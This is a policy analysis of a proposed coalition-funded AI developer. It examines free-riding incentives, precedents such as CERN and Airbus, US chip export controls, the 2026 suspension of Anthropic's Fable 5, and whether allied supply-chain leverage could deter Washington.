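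Leicht doubts that Britain, Japan or South Korea would reliably join, because each still hopes to get better access to American AI by dealing with Washington directly. Britain's case offers some support. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) notes that Britain was absent when 20 countries and the EU jointly called for controls on frontier models. The United States also has its own group for securing AI supply chains, Pax Silica. The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026) lists the EU, Britain, Japan, South Korea and Australia as members, but not Canada. Membership doesn't rule out joining another project, but it gives Washington a ready way to make separate offers.

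A numerical example shows how such an offer could work. The numbers are invented. Suppose five equal members each promise $100 billion, and the project has a 40 per cent chance of success. Success is worth $300 billion to each member. If one member leaves, the chance falls to 25 per cent, but the member that left can still buy the finished model and gets better terms from American suppliers. That is worth $150 billion to it. The United States also offers it $30 billion worth of data centres and guaranteed access. Before anyone has paid, the member's choice looks like this, in billions of dollars:

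staying = 0.40 × 300 − 100 = 20

leaving = 0.25 × 150 + 30 = 67.5

The member would gain more by leaving, even without the American offer, because it could still benefit from a project that the others paid for. The other four would then expect 0.25 × 300 − 100 = −25 each, so they would want to stop as well. A member that foresaw this collapse would expect no benefit from the others' work. It would then be choosing between 20 for staying and 30 from the American offer, so the offer would break up the coalition.

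Now suppose members can't get back what they have paid. That money is gone either way, so only payments still due affect the choice.

| Already paid | Still to pay | Value of staying | Value of leaving |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $100 billion | $20 billion | $67.5 billion |
| $25 billion | $75 billion | $45 billion | $67.5 billion |
| $50 billion | $50 billion | $70 billion | $67.5 billion |
| $100 billion | $0 | $120 billion | $67.5 billion |

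If members paid in four yearly instalments, each would be better off leaving at any point before its second payment. If they paid everything at the start, staying would be better from the first day, and the United States would have to raise its offer from $30 billion to over $82.5 billion to make leaving the better choice. This is why Leicht told 80,000 Hours that governments should commit their full contribution on day one, with no refunds. Limits on selling their shares would have a similar effect.

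But locking the money in doesn't give a government a reason to sign. It would still compare 20 for joining with 67.5 for staying out, and may be more cautious about a payment it can never recover. One remedy is to reserve the models for members, as the *Blueprint*'s proportional licences would partly do. Another is a treaty that takes effect only if all five ratify it, so that nobody can stay out and still benefit. If one country's refusal ended the project, Washington would also have little reason to keep paying that country to stay out.

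Open release makes free riding worse. If the project published its models, as Taylor and Tan suggest, outsiders would get nearly the same benefit as members. If outsiders' benefit were $300 billion, leaving would be worth $105 billion, and even a member that had already paid in full would have only a small reason to stay.

American offers may also be worth less than they appear. Britain signed a technology agreement with the United States that included data centres. According to Leicht, American negotiators then brought food safety standards into the talks, and OpenAI backed out of its part, citing copyright rules and energy prices. Governments that saw this might value a $30 billion promise at half that amount. In the example, leaving would then be worth $52.5 billion, still well above the $20 billion that staying is worth before anyone has paid.

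Members would also compete for sites and jobs. Data centres are fairly easy to divide because much of the work can run at separate sites, but researchers are harder to divide because they learn from working together. The *Blueprint* therefore proposes only a few core sites, while Leicht would put offices in several cities to attract staff and avoid depending on one government. Every host would gain some power over the project because it could delay a permit or cut the electricity, even if members had paid in advance.

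Voters could end the project too. Leicht's $80 billion for public support would subsidise electricity, pay regions that host data centres and compensate people the project harms. He calls it "effectively a package of bribes", but it may be one of the more necessary items, because a change of government in one large member could do as much damage as an American offer.

In *The Future's Not Set*, the blogger guywj replies to Leicht by suggesting that the same states first bargain together for access to American models, using their hold on parts of the chip supply chain. This would require similar political agreement but not the $500 billion. If the coalition fell apart, its members would have learned that they couldn't hold a joint developer together before paying for one. If it lasted, they could use its institutions for the larger project. The plan's weakness is the delay, which Leicht estimates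 costs over $100 billion every six months.

### What earlier joint projects achieved

The *Blueprint* cites CERN, Airbus, the fusion experiment ITER and the satellite organisation Intelsat as precedents, but warns that an AI partnership would have to move faster. The recent Franco-German fighter project is another relevant precedent.

| Project | Agreed | First result | Who was in control |
|---|---|---|---|
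| Intelsat | 1964 | Satellite in orbit, 1965 | An American company held 61% and managed it |
| CERN | 1953 | First accelerator, 1957 | Member states, with one vote each |
| Airbus | 1970 | First flight, 1972 | National manufacturers that divided the work |
| ITER | 2006 | Research planned for 2034 | Seven members, supplying most parts themselves |
| Franco-German fighter | 2017 | None; abandoned in 2026 | Dassault and Airbus, which couldn't agree |

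Intelsat was the fastest, and its members shared control least equally. Comsat, the American member, managed the organisation and bought its first satellite from an American manufacturer that had already put similar ones into orbit. No likely member of an AI coalition has a comparable lead over the others.

CERN shows that states can stay together in a joint project for decades. The laboratory carried on when Spain left in 1969, and Spain rejoined in 1983. Members pay in proportion to national income, which the *Blueprint* describes as a useful model. But CERN's budget is around 1.4 billion Swiss francs a year, less than 2 per cent of what Leicht's project would spend, and its largest machine started running 14 years after members approved it.

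Airbus is a closer precedent because it took customers from an established American company, as a joint developer would have to. Its first aircraft flew within two years of its founding. The British government had pulled out in 1969, but the British company Hawker Siddeley went on making the wings, so losing a member didn't stop the work. Airbus didn't deliver more aircraft in a year than Boeing until 2003, 33 years after its founding, and an AI coalition wouldn't have that long to catch up.

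ITER, the international fusion project, shows the risk of dividing work for political reasons. Each member makes components at home to benefit its own industry, and the parts have to fit together when they are assembled in France. The members originally expected to start experiments around 2016 at a cost of about €5 billion. The date has slipped by 18 years and the cost has passed €20 billion. A joint developer could avoid some of these problems by buying standard chips and servers, but it would repeat ITER's mistake if every member insisted on writing part of the training software.

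The fighter project came closest to Leicht's in cost, at an estimated €80 billion to €100 billion. France and Germany started it in 2017, and Spain joined later. *Germany and France drop joint fighter jet project* (Rinke, 2026) reported its end in June 2026. By then the partners had committed about €3.4 billion without building a flying demonstrator, according to The French Dispatch's *The Death of FCAS*. Antena 3's *Avionul european al viitorului e istorie* describes the dispute between the two main companies. Dassault wanted to lead the whole project and refused to give Airbus patents and sensitive information, while Airbus wanted a more equal partnership. They also disagreed about how to share the revenue. The French president and the German chancellor tried to settle the dispute and failed.

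An AI partnership that left existing companies in place could easily have the same argument over models and training methods. The *Blueprint* proposes an agreement that would protect each partner's existing secrets and share new ones, which is roughly what Dassault and Airbus couldn't agree on. Leicht's plan to buy the companies outright would avoid that dispute, because a single owner would hold all the patents. European AI companies may also be more willing to compromise than Dassault, which had already built successful fighters and believed it could build the next one alone.

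### Would it make AI more dangerous?

Another strong developer could speed up a race. A company that is six months ahead can spend up to six months testing a dangerous model without losing its lead. If a new competitor is only two months behind, that falls to two months. Leicht told 80,000 Hours that a follower that releases its models openly four months behind the frontier would put the United States "on a clock", because terrorists and hostile states would get every new capability within four months.

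How much competitive pressure a joint developer would add depends on how close it gets to the frontier and what it releases. The leading American developers already compete closely with one another, so a joint developer that was a year behind and kept its models private would add little pressure. One at the frontier would add a good deal, and it would be another party that had to accept any agreement to slow down.

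The *Blueprint* replies that a joint developer would spread control over AI more widely. A single state can easily keep a powerful system to itself, but members with different interests would find it harder to agree to do that. They would also have more influence over international rules, and their developer might push other developers to improve by attracting researchers who care about safety. Governments that own a developer could order it to slow down. The 20 countries that called for controls on frontier models included Canada and Australia, so at least two of Leicht's likely members have shown an interest in restraint.

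Joint ownership doesn't guarantee joint control. Leicht wants governments to stay out of technical decisions as far as possible, because he thinks interference would slow the company down. About seven founders would make most of the important choices, much as the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic do now. The *Blueprint* proposes that member states oversee an independent leadership but doesn't say which decisions they could overrule. A veto over dangerous training runs or releases would give member states real control, and the founding treaty would need to set out who can use it and how quickly.

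## Who could cut a coalition off, and what could it do in return?

The American government can stop companies from selling the chips a joint developer would need. Most allied countries can buy these chips without a licence today, but in June 2026 Washington cut off every foreign user of Anthropic's newest models with a single letter, and it could send Nvidia a similar one. The coalition's members could respond by withholding machines, memory or materials that American chip companies need.

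### How American rules reach a chip made in Taiwan

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, administers American export controls. They cover goods that leave the United States and also many that never enter it, through what lawyers call the foreign direct product rule. According to Compute Law Blog, a chip made abroad falls under American control if it meets three conditions:

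1. The chip is powerful enough to be on the control list.
2. Its maker used certain American software or technology, or made it in a plant that is itself a product of such technology.
3. Its destination or use is one that the rule names.

Almost every advanced chip from TSMC meets the first two conditions, because designers use American software and TSMC's factories contain American equipment. Shipping a chip from Taiwan to a Chinese customer therefore requires an American licence. A German customer is exempt only because of the last condition, and BIS can change the list of destinations.

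BIS can also act without writing a new rule, by sending a company an "is informed" letter. The company then immediately needs a licence for the export specified in the letter. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, notes that BIS has used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. In April 2025 the government gave Nvidia notice of this kind about its H20 chip, and Nvidia wrote off about $4.5 billion. A letter covering exports to a joint developer's data centres could stop deliveries the same day.

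### From the diffusion rule to the rules in force

In January 2025 the Biden administration published a worldwide licensing system, the AI diffusion rule. According to Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*, eighteen allies could buy chips almost freely, most other countries faced caps, and arms-embargoed countries such as China and Russia could buy no advanced chips. Much of the EU was not among the eighteen. Of the seven countries that later founded the European Future AI Initiative, Luxembourg and Poland were left out, so a shared cluster in Poland would have faced a cap, but one in Finland would not.

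The rule also covered the weights (trained parameters) of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, this included certain models that foreigners trained abroad on chips made with American technology. A joint developer that trained a closed model in Germany with as many operations as Grok 4 would have used five times the threshold. An exception for companies from certain allied countries might have exempted the developer, but Washington could have withdrawn it.

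The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would scrap the diffusion rule and not enforce it, but it didn't formally repeal the rule, so allied buyers relied on a press release for eighteen months. A year after the announcement, the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, concluded that the announcement was a rule under the law that lets Congress review regulations. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) therefore advised that the diffusion rule was still legally in effect.

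Policy toward China loosened and then tightened over the same period. In January 2026 BIS began to consider licences for Nvidia's H200 and similar chips case by case, if an American laboratory tested them first (Covington, *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports*, 2026). Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) links this to a 25 per cent tariff on the chips as they pass through the United States. In May BIS confirmed that subsidiaries of Chinese companies need licences wherever they operate (Crowell & Moring, *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities*, 2026).

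The present rule took effect on 19 November 2026. It formally repeals the diffusion rule, including the control on model weights, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). It also adds licence requirements for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exemption for many American-owned recipients. Its main purpose is to stop Chinese companies from renting large amounts of compute abroad. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) calls the rule good news for data centres in allied countries, because it doesn't ban them from using American chips.

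Allied data centres do have to watch their customers. A supplier needs a licence if it knows that a data centre anywhere will provide more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" to companies based in China or other restricted countries. This measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each number:

one H100 = 1,979 × 8 = 15,832 units

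12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758 H100s

The limit applies jointly to data centres that share work. A coalition that linked sites in ten countries would therefore have one allowance of about 758 H100s for all ten, and a single member that rented too much compute to a Chinese company could put the whole network's supply at risk. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) adds that chips already installed abroad can require a new authorisation if their use changes, and describes a procedure for adding countries to the licence list.

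A coalition that designed its own chip would still face these rules. Factories and packaging firms anywhere need a licence to hand over certain advanced chips unless BIS recognises the designer as "approved" or "authorized". Designers in most allied countries, but not Israel, can qualify for authorized status, according to Holland & Knight.

### The suspension of Fable 5

Anthropic released two versions of one model on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to selected organisations for defending computer systems. On 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using either version, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company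 couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both versions for everyone, including Americans. Its other models stayed available.

Researchers at Amazon had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. According to Rozenshtein, David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said that the weakness could help someone operate a cyber weapon and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the method had exposed only minor software flaws. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later reported that several weaker models, including the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws.

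The order was an "is informed" letter, and its legal basis was uncertain. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that Commerce cited a section on military intelligence in a few named countries but applied the order to foreigners from every country. Users receive a model's answers but not its weights or code, so it is doubtful that Anthropic "exports" anything by replying. Rozenshtein considers the authority plausible, at least for dangerous outputs. But he notes that the House of Representatives had passed a bill in January to extend export law to remote access, which suggests that existing law didn't clearly cover it.

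Those doubts wouldn't help a coalition if Washington blocked its chips, since chips are physical goods and export law plainly covers them. They also didn't keep Fable 5 online. A company sued on 23 June, eleven days after the order, but most of the harm to users had already happened by then.

Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*), and Fable 5 returned the next day after an absence of nearly three weeks. American organisations got Mythos 5 back first, after government approval on 26 June. At the end of the month, Anthropic was still negotiating access for its foreign partners. Clubic's *L'Europe a besoin de l'IA américaine... et c'est justement le problème* reports that about 150 organisations in more than fifteen countries had been using Mythos 5 for work such as checking power, water and health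 systems for weaknesses.

Allied governments protested but had little to offer or threaten. The European Commission said that emergency measures must not discriminate against partners. At the G7 summit in Évian a few days after the order, delegates and the American commerce secretary discussed exempting "trusted partners", which might be countries or companies (Reuters' *G7 leaders discuss 'trusted partners' access for cutting-edge US AI models*). President Macron argued that nobody would buy American AI if Washington could switch it off at any moment (Japan Today's *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access*). The summit ended without an agreement.

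Allied pressure may have helped a little, but Anthropic seems to have got its model back by satisfying Washington. It trained a new filter that blocks the reported method in over 99 per cent of cases, and it promised designated government partners earlier access to future models for testing before release. Leicht argues that the administration cut off the allies over a domestic security worry, without seriously considering them.

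Another such order could also disrupt a joint developer's work. Leicht's plan depends on American coding agents for its first 18 months, and the project could lose access to them in an evening. Losing the newest model for three weeks while older ones kept running would be a nuisance, but losing it for a year could leave the project without the tools that its competitors use every day.

### Why some countries can do this

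*Weaponized Interdependence*, a 2019 article by the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman, explains in general terms how a state can cut others off from a global network. Such networks tend to grow around a few hubs, because each new user gains most by connecting where others already are. A state with legal power over a hub can watch what passes through it (the "panopticon effect") and shut others out (the "chokepoint effect"). One of the article's main examples is SWIFT, the Belgian system that carries messages between banks. SWIFT cut off Iranian banks in 2012 under American and European pressure, and much of Iran's foreign trade became very difficult.

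On their account, a state needs both a hub and the laws and agencies to use it. The United States has both for AI chips, since Nvidia is an American company and BIS can send it a letter without first asking a court or Congress. The November rule also adds some of the panopticon effect, because suppliers are expected to keep records of the checks foreign data centres run on their customers.

The coalition's likely members have jurisdiction over important hubs, but each government controls only its own. Dada argues in *How Europe must respond to America's AI warning shot* that any one hub is fragile leverage and that the countries should use them together. Japan makes chip-making equipment, about half of the world's silicon wafers, and most of its photoresist, the light-sensitive coating factories need to print circuits.

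### The coercion shield

Leicht proposes a "coercion shield" for the joint developer. If Washington stopped chip sales, the coalition would stop supplying EUV machines, raw materials and, if East Asian countries took part, memory. He considers this more promising than the usual idea of using ASML as a weapon, because every member would join in and the threat would also target Nvidia. The coalition would demand only that Washington keep allowing sales.

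The two sides' threats would take effect at very different speeds. The table gives rough estimates, based on how the factories work, of how soon losing each supply would affect AI chip output. "Likely member" reflects who Leicht expects to join the coalition.

| Supply withheld | Main holder | Likely member? | First effect on AI chip output |
|---|---|---|---|
| New EUV machines | Netherlands, with German mirrors | Yes | A year or more |
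| Repairs and parts for EUV machines | Netherlands | Yes | Weeks to months |
| High-bandwidth memory | South Korea | Doubtful | Weeks to months, once stocks run out |
| Photoresist and silicon wafers | Japan | Doubtful | Months, depending on stocks |
| Finished processors | Taiwan | No | Within weeks |
| Sites with power | Canada, France, Norway | Mostly | None; slows new data centres |

A halt in EUV deliveries would take effect slowly because TSMC could keep making chips with the many machines it already has. In 2026 it was shorter of cleanroom space than of machines. By December 2026, TSMC's second Arizona plant probably had much of its equipment on order or on site. If the Netherlands had stopped deliveries then, the first large shortfall might have come at the planned Tainan plant, around March 2028, and it would only have slowed TSMC's growth.

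The joint developer would stop receiving new chips at once. If the compute used in the largest training runs grew fivefold a year, those runs would need about 7.5 times as much after those 15 months (5 to the power of 1.25). A cluster that was big enough when the dispute began would have only 13 per cent of the compute needed by the time the missing machines affected American companies.

Stopping repairs would work much faster, since EUV machines need constant attention from ASML's engineers. This is probably the most powerful threat that the EU could carry out alone. But it would hurt TSMC, Samsung and SK Hynix before it affected the US government, and the coalition's own chips come from the same factories. South Korea could act as quickly and harm fewer others by withholding HBM from Nvidia alone. So the countries that could make quick, precise threats are mostly ones that Leicht doubts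 would join.

American parts inside allied machines give Washington little help against a coalition that withholds those machines. ASML makes the light source for its EUV machines in San Diego, at a company it bought in 2013. Washington could block exports of the light source to stop ASML from building new machines, but that would only deepen the shortage the coalition was trying to create, and export rules can't force ASML to sell. The American parts matter more if the coalition wants to build its own advanced chip factory, because Washington could then withhold the light sources from it while both sides looked for substitutes.

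### Have threats like this worked?

China is the best evidence for the coercion shield. In October 2025 it announced sweeping export controls on rare earths, metals used in magnets, motors and weapons. About three weeks later the United States agreed to suspend for a year its new rule extending export restrictions to subsidiaries of blacklisted companies, and China suspended its new controls. A determined state that has a supply its opponent needs quickly can evidently win concessions on export rules, even from the Trump administration.

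China had advantages that the coalition lacks, though. One government made the decision, factories run short of magnets within months or even weeks, and China doesn't depend on American troops or weapons.

Japan's experience is less encouraging. In 2019, during a dispute about wartime labour, it tightened controls on exports of three chemicals that South Korean chipmakers needed. The chipmakers kept their factories running with stockpiles, other suppliers and some exports that Japan still permitted, and South Korea began paying companies to develop replacements. Japan lifted the controls in 2023. A threat like this may work once, but it also gives the target a reason to become less dependent.

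### Would Washington believe the threat?

American officials would have to guess whether the coalition would really stop its exports. Let B be the value to Washington of blocking the project, D the damage that an export halt would do to the United States, and p the chance that the coalition carries it out. Blocking is worthwhile only if

B > p × D

The threat could work even if the coalition were unlikely to carry it out. If blocking the coalition were worth $50 billion to Washington and a halt would cost American companies $500 billion, any chance of a halt above 10 per cent would be enough to deter Washington. Those figures are invented, but the loss from a halt could plausibly be very large, since the whole American AI industry depends on TSMC and HBM.

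The difficulty lies in p, the chance that an export halt would get the chips back. In the invented example of a five-member project, the members together expected to gain $100 billion before anyone had paid. Suppose p were 30 per cent. The halt would then be worth $30 billion to them, minus their companies' lost sales and any losses from US retaliation. The EU sold the United States over €500 billion of goods in 2024, so an extra 10 per cent tariff on that trade would add more than €50 billion a year in charges. Members would have good reason to back down, and American officials could work that out too.

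Military dependence lowers p further. South Korea and Japan host American troops and count on American help in a war, and Taiwan depends on the United States for most of its weapons. European governments rely on American intelligence and equipment. Ministers could worry about losing this support even without an open threat from Washington. Leicht expects pressure on security and trade as well as on AI.

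The EU would also be slow. Its Anti-Coercion Instrument, a 2023 law, allows it to restrict exports when another country uses economic pressure to change its policies. But the Commission can take four months to investigate, and member states can then take another two to agree, by qualified majority, that coercion has occurred. A leading developer's compute can double in those six months. The Dutch government could act sooner under its own export laws, but it would then take most of the blame.

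A coalition could improve its odds by agreeing in advance on who would withhold what and when, so that members didn't have to negotiate after a cutoff was announced. It could also have chips delivered as early as possible. The US government can't easily take back a chip already in a Finnish data centre, although it could cut off software updates and replacements. But early delivery is hard to get in a shortage, and chips from an early order soon fall behind the newest ones.

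### Whose side would Nvidia be on?

Leicht hopes Nvidia would argue for the coalition in Washington. It has more influence with the administration than Anthropic has, and it has often pressed for freer exports. He sees Nvidia's wish for more buyers as the main unofficial reason for letting it sell to China.

The coalition's orders alone may give it little leverage over Nvidia. Leicht budgets $275 billion to $300 billion for chips and data centres. If Nvidia received its usual two-thirds of that, its sales would rise by almost $50 billion a year for four years. That would add about 11 per cent to its data-centre sales, which were running at about $430 billion a year in late 2026. While demand exceeds supply, Nvidia could sell the same chips to other buyers and lose almost nothing.

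Nvidia would care far more about losing HBM or EUV machines than about sales to the coalition, because it has already committed hundreds of billions of dollars to future supply. The coercion shield is therefore a better way to enlist Nvidia than the promise of sales, provided the coalition includes the countries that can carry out the threat. The sales would matter more to Nvidia if demand from American developers fell.

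Its influence has limits. The November rule restricts sales in five growing markets, and the Treasury and the National Security Council directed its drafting, according to BIS (2026). Leicht also expects American intelligence agencies to become more worried as the project improves. The protection depends on Washington not taking the project seriously, so it would be weakest when the joint developer was close to success.

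### Trading leverage for access

A country that uses its leverage to protect a joint developer can't use it for anything else. Many authors would rather use it to guarantee access to American models. After the Fable 5 order, Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute said that Europe couldn't compete with such models and should secure access through contracts, data-centre investment and credible trade threats, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe*. Others quoted there disagreed, including Konrad Rieck of TU Berlin, who wanted Europe to build its own models because Washington can turn off American ones at any time.

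Dada combines the two views. She would support European developers but also invite American companies to build data centres in Europe in return for access to their best models for science, cyber-defence and the military. She wants to raise Europe's share of the world's AI compute from 5 to 20 per cent in five years. That is extremely ambitious, since the almost 21 gigawatts expected in Europe by 2031 would only keep its share at about 5 per cent. Reaching 20 per cent would take roughly 80 gigawatts, which would cost $3 trillion to $5 trillion at current prices.

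Even a smaller programme would bring chips to Europe, and an American company with billions of dollars invested there would have a strong reason to lobby for its host countries. But it couldn't guarantee what the US government would allow. In June 2026, the Commerce Department's letter overrode Anthropic's agreements with customers all over the world.

Phillips-Robins and colleagues propose a coalition of democracies that includes the United States. Members would approve one another's data-centre investments quickly, develop supplies of critical minerals together, do joint research on safety and security, and agree on how to report incidents. This would probably get more compute built in allied countries than any plan that Washington opposed. But the coalition's purpose is to stay ahead of authoritarian states, and it would leave chip and model exports under American control. Phillips-Robins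 and colleagues argue that the United States has strong incentives to cooperate with its partners, but those incentives didn't prevent the Fable 5 order, which came four days after Carnegie published the proposal on 8 June.

Aligning with a single power, an option Chatham House has discussed, goes further in the same direction. A close ally can hope for earlier access and a say in testing. Britain had some of this in 2026, when its AI Security Institute helped test Fable 5's safeguards before launch, but British users still lost the model along with everyone else. Alignment may still shorten the wait for the next model, but it leaves a country with few alternatives if relations get worse.

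Joint procurement, which Brookings has suggested, requires less of its members. Governments that buy compute or model access together can get lower prices and demand terms such as a notice period or the right to switch suppliers. They could also buy from suppliers outside the United States. But a contract can't oblige an American company to break American law, so these terms would protect the buyers better against the company than against its government.

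Pax Silica, which the United States launched in December 2025, offers its members cooperation on minerals, chips and investment, and a regular channel to American officials. Membership hasn't guaranteed favourable export rules. Singapore and Israel were among the first countries to sign, and less than a year later the November rule required licences for chips going to Singapore and excluded Israeli designers from authorised status.

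These strategies require less from Washington than a joint developer would, which makes the members' threats more credible. Stopping HBM deliveries to save a rival to OpenAI would be an extreme step. A threat to delay some exports unless allies get 90 days' notice before losing access to a model would be easier to believe, and the demand would be easier for Washington to accept. Macron's argument supports such a deal, since American companies also lose customers if their models seem unreliable. Leicht prefers access deals as long as they can work, but he doubts that rational economic incentives constrain the current administration.

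The most dependable kind of access would be a copy of the model's weights in a member's own data centre, with the right to keep running it if Washington stopped new deliveries. The November rule removed the specific control on exporting weights, so such a deal may be legally simpler than before, although BIS could still block it by letter before the copy arrived. Developers would be reluctant, because each copy gives thieves another chance to steal the weights. The member would also receive no newer versions once deliveries stopped, and on recent trends open-weight models would catch up with its copy in four to seven months.
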